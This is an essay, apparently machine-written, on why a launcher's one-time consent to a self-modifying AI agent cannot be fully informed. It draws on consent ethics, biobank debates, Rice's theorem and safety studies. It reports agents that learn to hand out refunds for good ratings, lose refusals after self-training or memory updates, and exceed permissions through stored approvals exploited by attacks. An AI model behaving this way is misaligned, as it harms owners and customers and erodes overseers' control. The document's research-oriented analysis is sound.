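# Why consent given at launch cannot be fully informed for AI agents that learn and modify themselves

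## Consent, disclosure and agents that change after launch

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, with the capacity to decide and adequate knowledge of what they are permitting. It became the central doctrine of medical ethics during the twentieth century, and related ideas of consent also appear in contract law and the handling of personal data. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching a database or making a payment, without a person directing each step. The launcher is the person or organisation that puts an agent into operation and permits it to act. Launchers usually give launch-time consent, which is permission given once, before the agent starts, based on the information they have at the time.

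An adaptive agent's model, memory, tools or way of working changes through use, so after six months it may behave differently from the agent its launcher approved. Some of the differences may come from self-modification, meaning changes the agent made to its own parts. The launcher could not have read about these changes before approving the agent, because they did not yet exist. The people who deal with the agent could not have read about them in advance either, and they often have less information than the launcher.

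### What consent does and what it requires

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, it distinguishes borrowing from stealing (Singh 2022, *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*). Philosophers sometimes call this the moral "magic" of consent. According to Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person consents to another person's doing something to them under a certain description. A patient who lets a physician touch them as part of a cancer examination, for instance, has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

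Ethicists usually break informed consent into five elements. The person must have the mental capacity to make the decision. Someone must disclose the relevant facts, and the person must understand them. The person must decide voluntarily, and must then consent by signing, speaking or making some recognised gesture, such as holding out an arm for a blood test. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, thought there might be more agreement on this list than on any other topic in the literature, but they declined to use it as a definition because it reflects the concerns of hospitals and courts. A doctor who undergoes a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent without any disclosure.

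Their own definition is an "autonomous authorization", in which a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, and either can occur without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old, Carol, decides after long thought to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. Her authorisation is autonomous but not legally effective. Conversely, a patient can sign a valid form and understand very little of it. Singh makes a similar complaint about software licences, which people accept because the terms are complex and they have no power to negotiate them. A launcher who clicks "agree" may likewise satisfy every rule without giving an informed authorisation.

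There are three standards for which facts a doctor must disclose. Under the reasonable physician standard, doctors disclose what their profession conventionally discloses. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from this standard, partly because there is no settled convention and partly because judges held that patients should decide which information matters. Under the reasonable patient standard, doctors disclose what a reasonable patient would find pertinent. Under the subjective standard, they disclose what the particular patient would find pertinent, given that patient's own, possibly unreasonable, idea of a good life. A surgeon might have to tell a pianist and an accountant roughly the same facts about a hand operation under the reasonable patient standard, but tell the pianist much more under the subjective one.

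These standards carry over easily to software. A vendor selling an AI agent to a shop owner could be expected to disclose what vendors normally mention, what a reasonable shop owner would want to know, or what matters to this particular owner, who may run on thin margins and worry about refunds. But all three standards only determine which known facts to disclose. With an adaptive agent, the vendor cannot disclose some of the facts that would matter most to the launcher, such as which tools the agent will have built by spring, because those facts do not exist yet.

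No standard of consent requires complete information. Eyal points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody can be "fully informed" if that means knowing all the facts. A participant in a drug trial, for example, needs to know the main risks but not much about the history of the disease. It is more useful to call a person fully informed when they know every fact that bears on the decision, and adequately informed when they know enough of those facts for their consent to be valid. How much is enough is disputed, especially when no inquiry could have uncovered the missing facts.

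### Authorising an agent and bearing its effects

A shop owner might launch a customer-service agent that answers customers' messages and can pay refunds from a budget the owner sets. The agent also writes its own memory and builds its own tools. Agents that process refunds are already on sale. Amazon Web Services added them to its customer-service product in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

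By launching the agent, the owner authorises it. According to Faden and Beauchamp, someone who authorises an action takes on responsibility for it and uses whatever right, power or control they hold to give another the right to act. They can do this broadly, by setting general guidelines, or narrowly, by permitting one carefully described procedure. The shop's owner therefore takes on some responsibility for refunds that they never look at individually. The owner can hand over only the authority they have. They can let the agent spend the shop's money because it is theirs to spend, but they cannot, merely by launching the agent, give it a right to use a customer's home address in ways the customer never permitted.

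The customers are affected parties because they bear the agent's effects without having launched it. The agent may turn down a fair claim, keep notes about them, or pass their details to a tool it has built. A surgical patient both authorises the surgeon and lives with the result. An agent's owner authorises it and bears some of the effects, such as an emptied refund budget, but customers bear others. If the agent does something to a customer that would wrong them without their permission, the customer must be the one to give that permission, and the owner's consent at launch does not include it.

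Singh illustrates the same split with a user, Alice, whose agent posts a photograph of her with her friends. Alice may have already consented, but the agent still needs her friends' consent. Singh adds that ideally anyone whom an action harms, or might harm, must consent to it. This ideal is very demanding, and ordinary morality does not always follow it. A rival shop that loses trade because of a good refund service has no veto over it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eyal gives the example of traffic regulation. Changing the rules can alter accident rates on a large scale, yet few people think that each citizen must agree to the change. The consent of affected parties therefore matters for only some of an agent's effects.

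Putting up with something is also different from permitting it. Faden and Beauchamp compare some patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. A customer who keeps typing because the chat window is the only way to reach the shop may be submitting in much the same way.

Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the security and privacy of AI agents raised a related concern. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an account of the meeting, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write that existing mechanisms treat consent as a single event, which is over once the user has agreed to an action and the action has taken place. But an agent's task can branch into many smaller actions that involve other services and other agents. It can also affect bystanders who have never interacted with the agent, and the experts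 left open whose consent should govern those effects.

### How an adaptive agent changes

Every agent does things that its launcher did not list. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a user often cannot specify all the steps of a task in advance, and that an agent is useful partly because it works them out. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and lets the car choose the route. An adaptive agent adds further uncertainty because the system that works out the steps is itself changing.

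Most current agents run on a large language model, which is trained on text and whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical parameters. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that these parameters typically stay fixed after deployment. Developers who want an agent to improve with experience therefore have to add a way for it to change. Computer scientists call an agent self-evolving when it makes these changes itself while it runs.

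*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) identifies four parts of an agent that can change: the model, memory, tools and workflow. Some systems retrain their own model's parameters, as in Absolute-Zero, where one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Memory is the store of notes and past cases that an agent consults when it meets a new task. Tools are programs that the agent can call, such as a payment function. Some agents write new tools and keep them for later, and others fetch code from public sites such as GitHub. The workflow is the arrangement of steps, or of several cooperating agents, used to do the work. Software can search through alternative arrangements and keep whichever scores best.

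An agent can change a great deal while its model stays the same. *Voyager*, one of the systems that *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes, builds up a library of executable skills without any change to the model's parameters. The paper counts storing a record as self-evolution only if the record shapes later behaviour. An archive of old customer chats, for example, changes the shop's agent only once the agent starts searching it before answering.

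Shao and colleagues write θ for the four parts taken together and describe the change with one rule:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the agent's state when it begins task i. The trajectory τᵢ is the sequence of situations and actions during that task. The feedback rᵢ comes either from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the agent's own assessment of its work. The update procedure f takes these three things and returns the agent's state at the start of the next task. Designers try to choose f to maximize the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all the tasks, where u is a utility function that usually measures performance. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) includes this aim in its definition of a self-evolving agent as one that modifies itself "with the explicit objective of improving future performance".

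Under this rule, the agent's state after a hundred tasks depends on its starting state, the update procedure, and a hundred trajectories with their feedback. At launch, a launcher with enough access and skill could inspect the starting state and the procedure. The trajectories depend on customers who have not written yet, and each one also depends on the state the agent has reached by then. In some experimental systems, the procedure can change too. *Gödel Agent*, another example in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, modifies its own implementation. Developers can also change an agent after the launcher has consented, for instance by replacing its underlying model, though this is not self-modification.

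### One update in the shop

Chen and colleagues divide a single update into smaller steps, which the shop's agent can illustrate. A customer writes that a kettle arrived dented. The agent looks up the order, refunds 40 dollars and apologises, and the customer leaves a five-star rating. The update procedure uses the record of the exchange and the rating to generate candidate changes. One is a memory note that prompt refunds earn high ratings. Another is a small tool that fills in the refund form automatically. Making no change is also an option. A selection step then scores the candidates for usefulness and checks them against any authorisation rules the designers built in. If the note scores best and no rule excludes it, the agent writes it to memory, and the update is complete.

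The next day another customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The agent retrieves the note and offers a refund that nobody requested. Shao and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a service agent learns a biased link between refunds and positive feedback, and they tested whether current models develop such habits. This can happen without a malicious customer or a fault in the model. The owner authorised refunds, and every payment so far is within the budget. But the owner never considered a practice of paying for good ratings, which grew out of a note the agent wrote after launch. Chen and colleagues write that an update that worked once has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse".

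Two claims about the owner's consent can be tested. The first is that consent given at launch to an agent that learns and modifies itself cannot be fully informed, because some facts relevant to the decision do not exist yet. Even if this is true, the consent could still be valid if the owner knew enough. The second claim is that consent stays meaningful only with continuing revocability, a standing power to withdraw the permission so that the agent may no longer act under it. A single sound case of meaningful consent that nobody can withdraw would refute this second claim.

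## What consent given at launch covers

The scope of a consent is the set of acts it permits. The shop owner permitted an agent that answers messages and pays refunds. Later, the agent starts offering refunds to win good ratings, and whether the owner permitted that depends on the scope of the original consent. There are three plausible readings of that scope. On the snapshot reading, the owner permitted the system as it stood at launch. On the blanket reading, the owner permitted whatever it would become. On the bounded reading, the owner permitted a stated process of change within stated limits.

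### What fixes the scope of a consent

All consent leaves some details open. In *The Scope of Consent*, Neil C. Manson argues that people permit types of act, so someone who lends a camera need not know which pictures the borrower will take. Manson calls consent "open-but-bounded" and compares it to asking a shopkeeper for five red apples. The shopkeeper can choose which apples to give, but they must be red.

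Manson's main example is a patient who lets a clinician take blood, unaware that the syringe was made in Scotland. The clinician does not wrong the patient by using it. If people permitted only what they had in mind, no act would be permissible, because every act has countless features nobody has thought about. Manson explains that the clinician needs permission to puncture the patient's skin but not to use Scottish goods. The scope of consent therefore depends on what the person intends to permit and on background norms about which acts need permission. Manson, like Eyal, dismisses the idea of consent informed by every fact.

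O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, gives consent a much narrower scope. On this view, consent to an act under one description does not extend to the act's consequences or to more specific descriptions of it, so people consent to rather little. For example, a person may agree to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and in O'Neill's view that person has not consented to receiving the bad news.

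Manson would reply that agreeing to something differs from permitting it. The patient never agreed to a Scottish syringe but did permit the clinician to use one. The distinction works well for individual refunds, since the owner never agreed to pay 40 dollars for a dented kettle but did permit the agent to make payments of that type. It helps less with buying good ratings, because an employee would normally need permission to spend the shop's money that way.

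Philosophers also disagree about whether the consenting person's private intentions determine what the consent covers. Tom Dougherty's book, also called *The Scope of Consent*, compares three accounts. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates them with a friend who borrows a summer home and wants to bring a dog. On one account, the friend may bring the dog if the owner intends to allow it. On another, the owner must also have successfully communicated that intention. Dougherty prefers a third, on which the dog is allowed if the evidence that both people should accept supports reading the invitation that way, including evidence the friend had a duty to gather, for instance by asking.

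Dougherty's account would put some of the burden on the vendor of the shop's agent. A vendor who knows that the agent rewrites its own memory, and could easily ask the owner about refunds, cannot infer much from a click on "launch". Woodard objects that the account gives little guidance in real disputes, because the parties will disagree about which evidence is reasonable. An owner and a vendor would probably disagree about this after an expensive month, which is a practical reason to write the limits down beforehand.

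### Specific, blanket and broad consent

Medical researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Biobanks store blood or tissue, along with health data, for scientists to reuse. Donors usually consent once, before anyone has planned most of the studies. The three readings of a launcher's consent correspond roughly to what this debate calls specific, blanket and broad consent.

Specific consent covers one study, and researchers must ask again before the next. Its defenders argue that consent is informed only if donors know how scientists will use their samples. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, accept that this model suits traditional clinical research, where the main risks are physical and specific to a particular study. But a biobank may supply samples to dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Donors who receive a request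 for each one may stop answering or agree without reading, and the missing answers can bias the research.

The snapshot reading has the same problem, but more severe. If the agent updates its memory after every conversation, the approved version may be gone by the first afternoon. Under this reading, the owner's consent lapses at the first material change, and the agent then acts without permission until the owner consents again. An owner who had to approve every update would soon approve them without reading, or would turn off the learning that made the agent worth buying.

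Blanket consent places no restrictions on future use. *From genetic privacy to open consent*, by Lunshof, Chadwick and colleagues, describes the most defensible similar approach, the "open consent" used by the Personal Genome Project. The project publishes participants' genetic and health data and promises no privacy or anonymity, because a promise it could not keep would invalidate their consent. A vendor could likewise tell the owner that nobody knows what the agent will become. The owner would not be deceived, and the consent would never lapse.

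If the owner gives blanket consent, nothing the agent does can exceed the owner's permission. The owner could complain that buying ratings was bad business, but not that it was unauthorised. Blanket consent also cannot give the agent more authority than the owner has, so it does not cover anything that needs the customers' own consent. European law rejects blanket consent for health data. According to Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, researchers there must narrow the purposes to specific areas and types of question. American rules require a broad consent to state how long researchers may use the material, but that period can be indefinite.

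Broad consent lies between these two, though writers define it differently. A table in *‘It is an entrustment’*, a paper on biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, defines it as covering future research "of any kind at any time", provided suitable governance is in place. The interview study *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* describes it as typically also limiting the types of research, such as by excluding commercial use. The European Data Protection Board, in a factsheet on scientific research (EDPB, 2026), accepts broad consent for "a certain area" of research when the exact purposes are not yet known. A biobank can therefore limit what researchers may do, specify who must approve it, or both. The bounded reading of the launcher's consent needs both, since it covers a process of change as well as its permitted results.

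The best argument for broad consent is that people delegate decisions all the time. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, give the example of asking a friend to order for you in a restaurant. They reject as a "fallacy" the idea that only specific consent can be valid. Someone who delegates a choice needs different information from someone who makes it. The person delegating needs to know how the delegate will choose, which values will guide the choice and what it is meant to achieve. Mikkelsen and colleagues add that a donor's main risks, such as leaks of personal data, depend more on how the biobank is run than on any particular study. A donor can learn the biobank's rules when signing, even though the studies do not exist yet.

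The best argument against it comes from UK Biobank, which holds data on half a million volunteers. Its stated purpose is to support research that improves the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and promotes health. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) reports that the biobank approved projects by insurance firms and consumer genetic-testing companies, and that research using its data contributed to scores for predicting "intelligence" in embryo screening. Barn argues that some of these uses fell outside the stated purpose. Donors may also not have understood what that purpose allowed, because the information they received explained health research mainly through examples of disease and treatment. In the meantime, an in-house committee had replaced the independent council that once oversaw the biobank's ethical framework.

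Barn's evidence shows that stated limits can fail when their wording is loose and the people applying them change. It does not show that limits are useless, since Barn could not have accused UK Biobank of breaking its terms if donors had given blanket consent. Delegating to an adaptive agent raises a further difficulty. The friend in the restaurant has fairly stable tastes, and an ethics committee is separate from the studies it reviews, but an adaptive agent may propose changes to itself, select among them and then act on the result. If it can also alter how it selects them, the owner has delegated to a chooser whose way of choosing may change. The bounded reading therefore works only if the agent cannot rewrite its own limits.

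### Five changes to the shop's agent

Suppose the owner writes down some limits at launch. The agent may keep notes about customers to handle their orders. It may refund up to 50 dollars for damaged or missing goods, out of a single monthly budget. Only one copy may run, and only for customers in one country. The vendor may replace the underlying model if the new one passes an agreed set of test conversations. The table shows which changes the owner's consent would then cover.

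| Change | Snapshot reading | Blanket reading | Bounded reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns customers' names | Inside, if the change is too small to be material | Inside | Inside, if it uses the names for orders |
| It replaces its refund rule | Outside | Inside | Outside, if the new rule covers other grounds or larger sums |
| A new model replaces the old one | Outside | Inside | Inside, if the new model passes the tests |
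| It makes a copy of itself | Unclear | Inside | Outside |
| It moves to a new market | Inside, if the system itself is unchanged | Inside | Outside |

The agent could use a seemingly harmless note of a customer's name to greet that customer or to single them out for complaining often. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a voice actor who permits the use of recordings for audiobooks, though the model trained on them could also generate political endorsements in the actor's voice. A limit on the purposes for which the agent may use data would cover this kind of shift, which a limit on what data it may store would miss.

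The refund rule is the clearest case, because an agent that starts refunding anyone who complains twice is no longer the system the owner saw and exceeds the limits the owner set. Replacing the model is harder to judge, because customers might notice no difference. The snapshot reading excludes it because a central part of the system is new. On the bounded reading, the answer depends on whether the test conversations resemble the ones the shop will have.

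If an agent is copied, the owner's consent to the original may not cover the copy. Manson points out that a woman who lets one person into her home has not let anyone else in. The copy will meet different customers and learn different things, although it may seem to be the system the owner approved because it starts with the same model, memory and tools. Two copies could also spend twice as much if each had its own budget, so the owner's budget should cover all copies together.

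Consent usually assumes a setting, even when nobody mentions it. In Manson's example, someone says yes to a kiss, and the other person leaves the room and comes back twenty years later. Few people would think the permission still stood. This suggests that the snapshot reading is wrong to attach permission only to the system. On that reading, permission would still hold if an unchanged agent started answering customers in the new market abroad, where the language and the law on refunds are different. If the owner deliberately makes the move, that decision may itself count as fresh consent, but if the vendor or the agent makes it, the owner has decided nothing new.

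### Why "material change" is hard to define

The snapshot reading needs a definition of material change, or consent would lapse after every conversation. The bounded reading needs one for changes that its limits do not mention. Medical guidance offers little help in defining the term. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, a study of repeated consent in long-term research, describes international guidance as vague. It quotes the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which tells researchers to seek consent again when "material changes occur in the conditions or the procedures of a study" but leaves them to interpret "material".

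Whether the owner would have refused at launch if they had known about a change may not be a reliable test of whether their consent covers it. Manson rejects a similar test. In one of his cases, a woman consents to casual sex with a man who takes it as the start of a relationship and then pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known, but her consent was still valid. Similarly, an owner might have refused to launch an agent if they had known it would provoke one customer into posting a damaging review, but the conversation with that customer could still fall well within what the owner permitted.

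The technical size of a change is no better as a measure. A new model may replace billions of parameters and give much the same answers, while a one-sentence note about ratings can change how the shop spends its money. Small changes can also add up. If the agent raises its refund ceiling by a dollar a week, no version differs much from the one before, but after a year the ceiling has doubled. A reviewer would have to compare each version with the one the owner approved, as well as with the one before it.

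Manson's account suggests a more promising approach, which is to call a change material when it affects something that requires permission. People can also make more things require their permission. A patient with a phobia of Scottish goods can tell the clinician not to use a Scottish syringe, and the syringe's origin then matters. The shop owner could similarly forbid refunds in exchange for ratings. The owner does not have to think of every abuse, because "refunds only for damaged or missing goods" already excludes paying for ratings. Such general limits are the bounded reading's main advantage because they can apply to changes that nobody foresaw.

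But general wording has to be interpreted. Nogel (2026), in *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*, proposes "bounded" consent for genetic research and lists major changes that should prompt a new review, such as entering a new research area, using a new data source, changing a model's main purpose or starting clinical use. This list is useful, but reviewers still have to decide which purpose is the "main" one. Researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe for diabetes research, using a consent meant to cover any "behavioral/medical" research. *The moral concerns of biobank donors* recounts that the tribe later discovered the samples had also been used for other purposes, and the case became a well-known controversy. Consent broad enough to cover unexpected uses can also cover uses that the person signing would never have imagined.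 Sheehan and colleagues note that specific consent also needs interpretation, because someone must still judge whether it covers a new use.

The person who consented can change as well. Rothstein and colleagues describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank unlimited access to future health records. Years later, those records include a mental illness or domestic violence, so the consent covers more sensitive information even if the biobank hasn't changed. Similarly, if a shop owner starts selling medicines, an old permission to keep notes on customers might now cover much more sensitive information.

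### Approvals that outlast their context

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how software can keep a permission after the circumstances behind it have changed. The study examined eight coding agents in commercial or public use. These agents ask the user before taking certain sensitive actions, and some store the answer so they don't have to ask again. The paper calls permission kept in this way "residual authority".

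To work out each agent's authorisation rules, the researchers traced its code from where a user's approval is stored to where the software later consults it. They held the stored approvals fixed, varied one feature of an action at a time, and checked whether the agent proceeded or asked again. Repeating the check in later tasks and sessions showed how long the approvals lasted. Four of the agents, Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode, turned approvals into reusable rules, but they differed in how precisely they matched later actions against those rules.

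Zhang and colleagues next measured the share of actions originally needing approval that went through without a new request after a history of ordinary tasks. Goose matched only the tool's name and let all of these actions through after one task. Gemini CLI matched the base command, and the share rose from 12% after one task to 84% after 64. Codex matched the opening part of a command and OpenCode matched the exact command, but their shares after 64 tasks were similar, at 12% and 11%. How much an approval covered in practice therefore depended on how closely later work resembled earlier work, as well as on how narrowly the rule was written.

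The researchers also simulated 508 attack cases with six families of language models and found that stored approvals raised attackers' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. As approvals accumulated, more of the models' harmful attempts went ahead without a request for approval, though the models generally did not make more such attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 rarely attempted the harmful actions, and attacks on them almost never succeeded. The researchers then confirmed the problem in the real approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, where stored approvals raised attackers' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across 55 cases.

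After 64 tasks in the simulation, attacks on the four vulnerable model families succeeded in 11.4% to 35.1% of cases when an approval applied to a whole tool, and in 1.2% to 3.9% when it applied only to the same resource as before. Some attacks still succeeded because the match covered the action and the resource but not the reason for the approval or the surrounding conditions. The same action can serve a different task, or have a different effect, once those conditions have changed.

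Binding each approval to a single task brought the success rate to zero, but users then had to approve legitimate actions again in every new task. This resembles the snapshot reading, which also requires burdensome repeated requests. The study concerns approvals for particular actions, which are narrower than a launcher's consent to a whole agent. Changes in the agents' surroundings were enough to cause the problem, even when the agents did not modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the circumstances that gave an approved action its meaning, and asking for approval again when a change in them alters that meaning. They leave open how to identify the smallest set of circumstances worth storing, and an owner who writes limits for an adaptive agent has to make much the same choice before launch.

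## Why an agent's later behaviour, goals and surroundings cannot be foreseen

The shop owner has to write the agent's limits before launch, using what they know or can guess at that point. They could remove some of their ignorance by reading the vendor's test results, running the agent on last year's messages, or asking other shops how their agents behaved. Irreducible ignorance is what no inquiry before the event can remove. How much of it remains depends on what the owner is trying to predict, because some facts about an adaptive agent are much easier to foresee than others.

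### Risks, unknown probabilities and surprises

With a known risk, the owner knows what could happen and roughly how often it does. If the vendor's records show that 2% of refunds go to the wrong customer, the owner can budget for those errors. With an unknown probability, the owner can describe the outcome but has no sound basis for estimating how likely it is. For example, the owner can imagine the agent leaking a customer's address through a tool it has written, but there are no records of how tools that don't exist yet perform. Other outcomes are surprises nobody has thought of, so the owner can neither estimate their probability nor write a limit that names them.

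A vendor can disclose a known risk as a figure. If the probability is unknown, the vendor can describe the outcome and admit that nobody knows how likely it is. But it can only warn that there may also be outcomes nobody has foreseen, which is true of almost any product and gives the owner little to act on.

An outcome that nobody had imagined can become one that people can imagine but can't assign a probability to. Before researchers described service agents that hand out refunds to win good ratings, most shop owners would probably never have thought of this behaviour. An owner who has read about it can picture it, but still can't say how likely it is in their own shop. With ordinary products, experience eventually shows how likely a failure is, as when a car maker counts brake failures across thousands of identical cars. Likelihoods are harder to estimate for adaptive agents, because two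 shops that launch identical agents in January will have different ones by March, each shaped by its own customers.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) limits what a program could do if the owner used it to inspect the agent's code for dangerous behaviour instead of trying to predict that behaviour. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, meaning the output they give for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

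*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to AI through the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a checker could always determine whether an agent would ever pay a refund above 50 dollars, it could also be used to solve the halting problem. For any program M and input i, one could build an agent that runs M on i and pays a single refund, of 60 dollars, only if M finishes. Checking whether the agent would ever pay a refund above 50 dollars would then show whether M finishes. Since no algorithm can do that for every program, the checker cannot exist.

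*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every function but still allows a correct answer about a particular one. Some agents can therefore be predicted. For example, an agent that replies "thank you" to every message will never pay a refund. Engineers can also design software so that others can check it. The shop could send every payment through a small separate program that the agent cannot edit and that rejects anything above 50 dollars. If that program is correct and the agent has no other way to pay, the limit holds however the agent changes.

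*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents self-modification as an operation Φ that turns a program x into its modified successor, Φ(x). The successor may be unsafe even if x was certified as safe. The paper applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe under Φ, and proves that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it has this property. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that no longer change what they compute.

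That conclusion is stronger than the shop's case supports. The payment program stays fixed while the agent around it changes, so the owner can have a lasting guarantee about payments without freezing the agent. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that engineers can use such protections, but says each one sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that someone could check a single finite system at a single moment, although the computation may take impossibly long. It is much harder to guarantee behaviour that cannot easily be defined precisely. A short program can compare a payment with 50 dollars, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every unfair reply to a customer.

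### Predicting the result without the moves

A club chess player cannot predict every move a grandmaster will make. If they could, they could play those moves themselves and would be just as strong. They may guess some moves, such as an obvious recapture. They can also be almost certain that the grandmaster will beat them, because they know the grandmaster wants to win and is better at chess.

The owner is in a similar position if the agent is better than they are at handling customers. They might correctly predict that ratings will rise without knowing what the agent will write to anyone. But such a prediction covers only the result the agent is pursuing, not side effects such as what happens to the refund budget. It also fails if the owner is wrong about the goal. Suppose the owner thinks the agent is trying to solve customers' problems, when its updates favour whatever earns five stars.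 The owner will expect fewer complaints and may get more refunds instead. Learning can make both problems worse, because the agent may become too skilled for the owner to follow or may start pursuing something else.

### Four experiments on agents that changed

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have unintended and undesirable results. They looked for it separately in the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

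To study changes to the model itself, the researchers examined systems that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. These included Absolute-Zero, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and AgentGen, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. All of them became less safe after self-training. When the researchers trained two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and concentrates its training on its own recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

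The largest fall in refusals from memory alone occurred in SE-Agent, a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and drew strategies from its attempts. It then refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code when tested without the strategies and 54.4% when tested with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's parameters did not change, so a launcher who checked only the model would have missed the change in behaviour.

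Shao and colleagues tested the refund habit in another memory experiment, using 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. They tested seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model behaved unsafely without the history, but when it was included, leading models chose actions that had earned high ratings and harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

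Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the results show what a biased memory can do but not how often one would form. They therefore also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, testing the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and started to associate refunds with high ratings. The simulation was small, but it suggests that a single conversation can be enough to start the habit.

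In the tool-building test, eight models attempted 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could build a tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. The second was a similar request with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could write to a sensitive system file. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of them.

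Software called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps in a coding agent's workflow to improve its scores on ordinary programming problems. The agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-72B, then refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%. The new workflow generated three independent answers and combined them into one. The combining step could favour a more detailed answer, which may also be more harmful when the request is malicious. An owner who had read this workflow before approving it would have had little reason to object.

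### Results on newer models

Studies from 2026 give a mixed picture of whether newer models resist these changes better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the same laboratory, repeated the memory test on eleven newer models, again with 40 cases. Ten of the models became less safe. In customer service, GPT-5.2 went from 0% unsafe responses to 100%, although it stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields. With so few cases, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the two models is too wide to be explained by chance. A model that did well in the memory test did not always use its own tools safely. In the tool test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved unsafely in 40% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-5.2.

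A separate team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found a smaller but more consistent effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave agents experience from harmless web and household tasks only, then tested them with harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests than before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23% on one set of web tasks and from 30.1% to 39% on household tasks. Longer prompts can also affect a model's behaviour, so the researchers padded the instructions to the same length without including any experience, and the rates stayed close to their original levels. They concluded that the content of the experience caused the increase, because it recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that unsafe responses dropped substantially when researchers removed the evolved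 memory.

Retraining still had a large effect in 2026. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families through 500 steps of self-training, using two training methods. Refusal rates fell by roughly 25 percentage points and settled at around 70% to 75%.

An agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task, so some before-and-after differences may be due to chance. To account for this, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving agent with one that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants and ran on GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 or Kimi K2.5. In the main result, the evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanging agents failed none, but the researchers had searched for tasks that would produce this difference.

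The fairer comparison uses every task tried during the search. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their unchanging partners failed 833 (24%). Only the evolving agent failed on 514 tasks, and only its partner failed on 242. Self-modification therefore made the agents less safe overall, though some avoided failures that their partners made. Even these rates come from a search for failures, so they are probably higher than an owner would see in everyday use.

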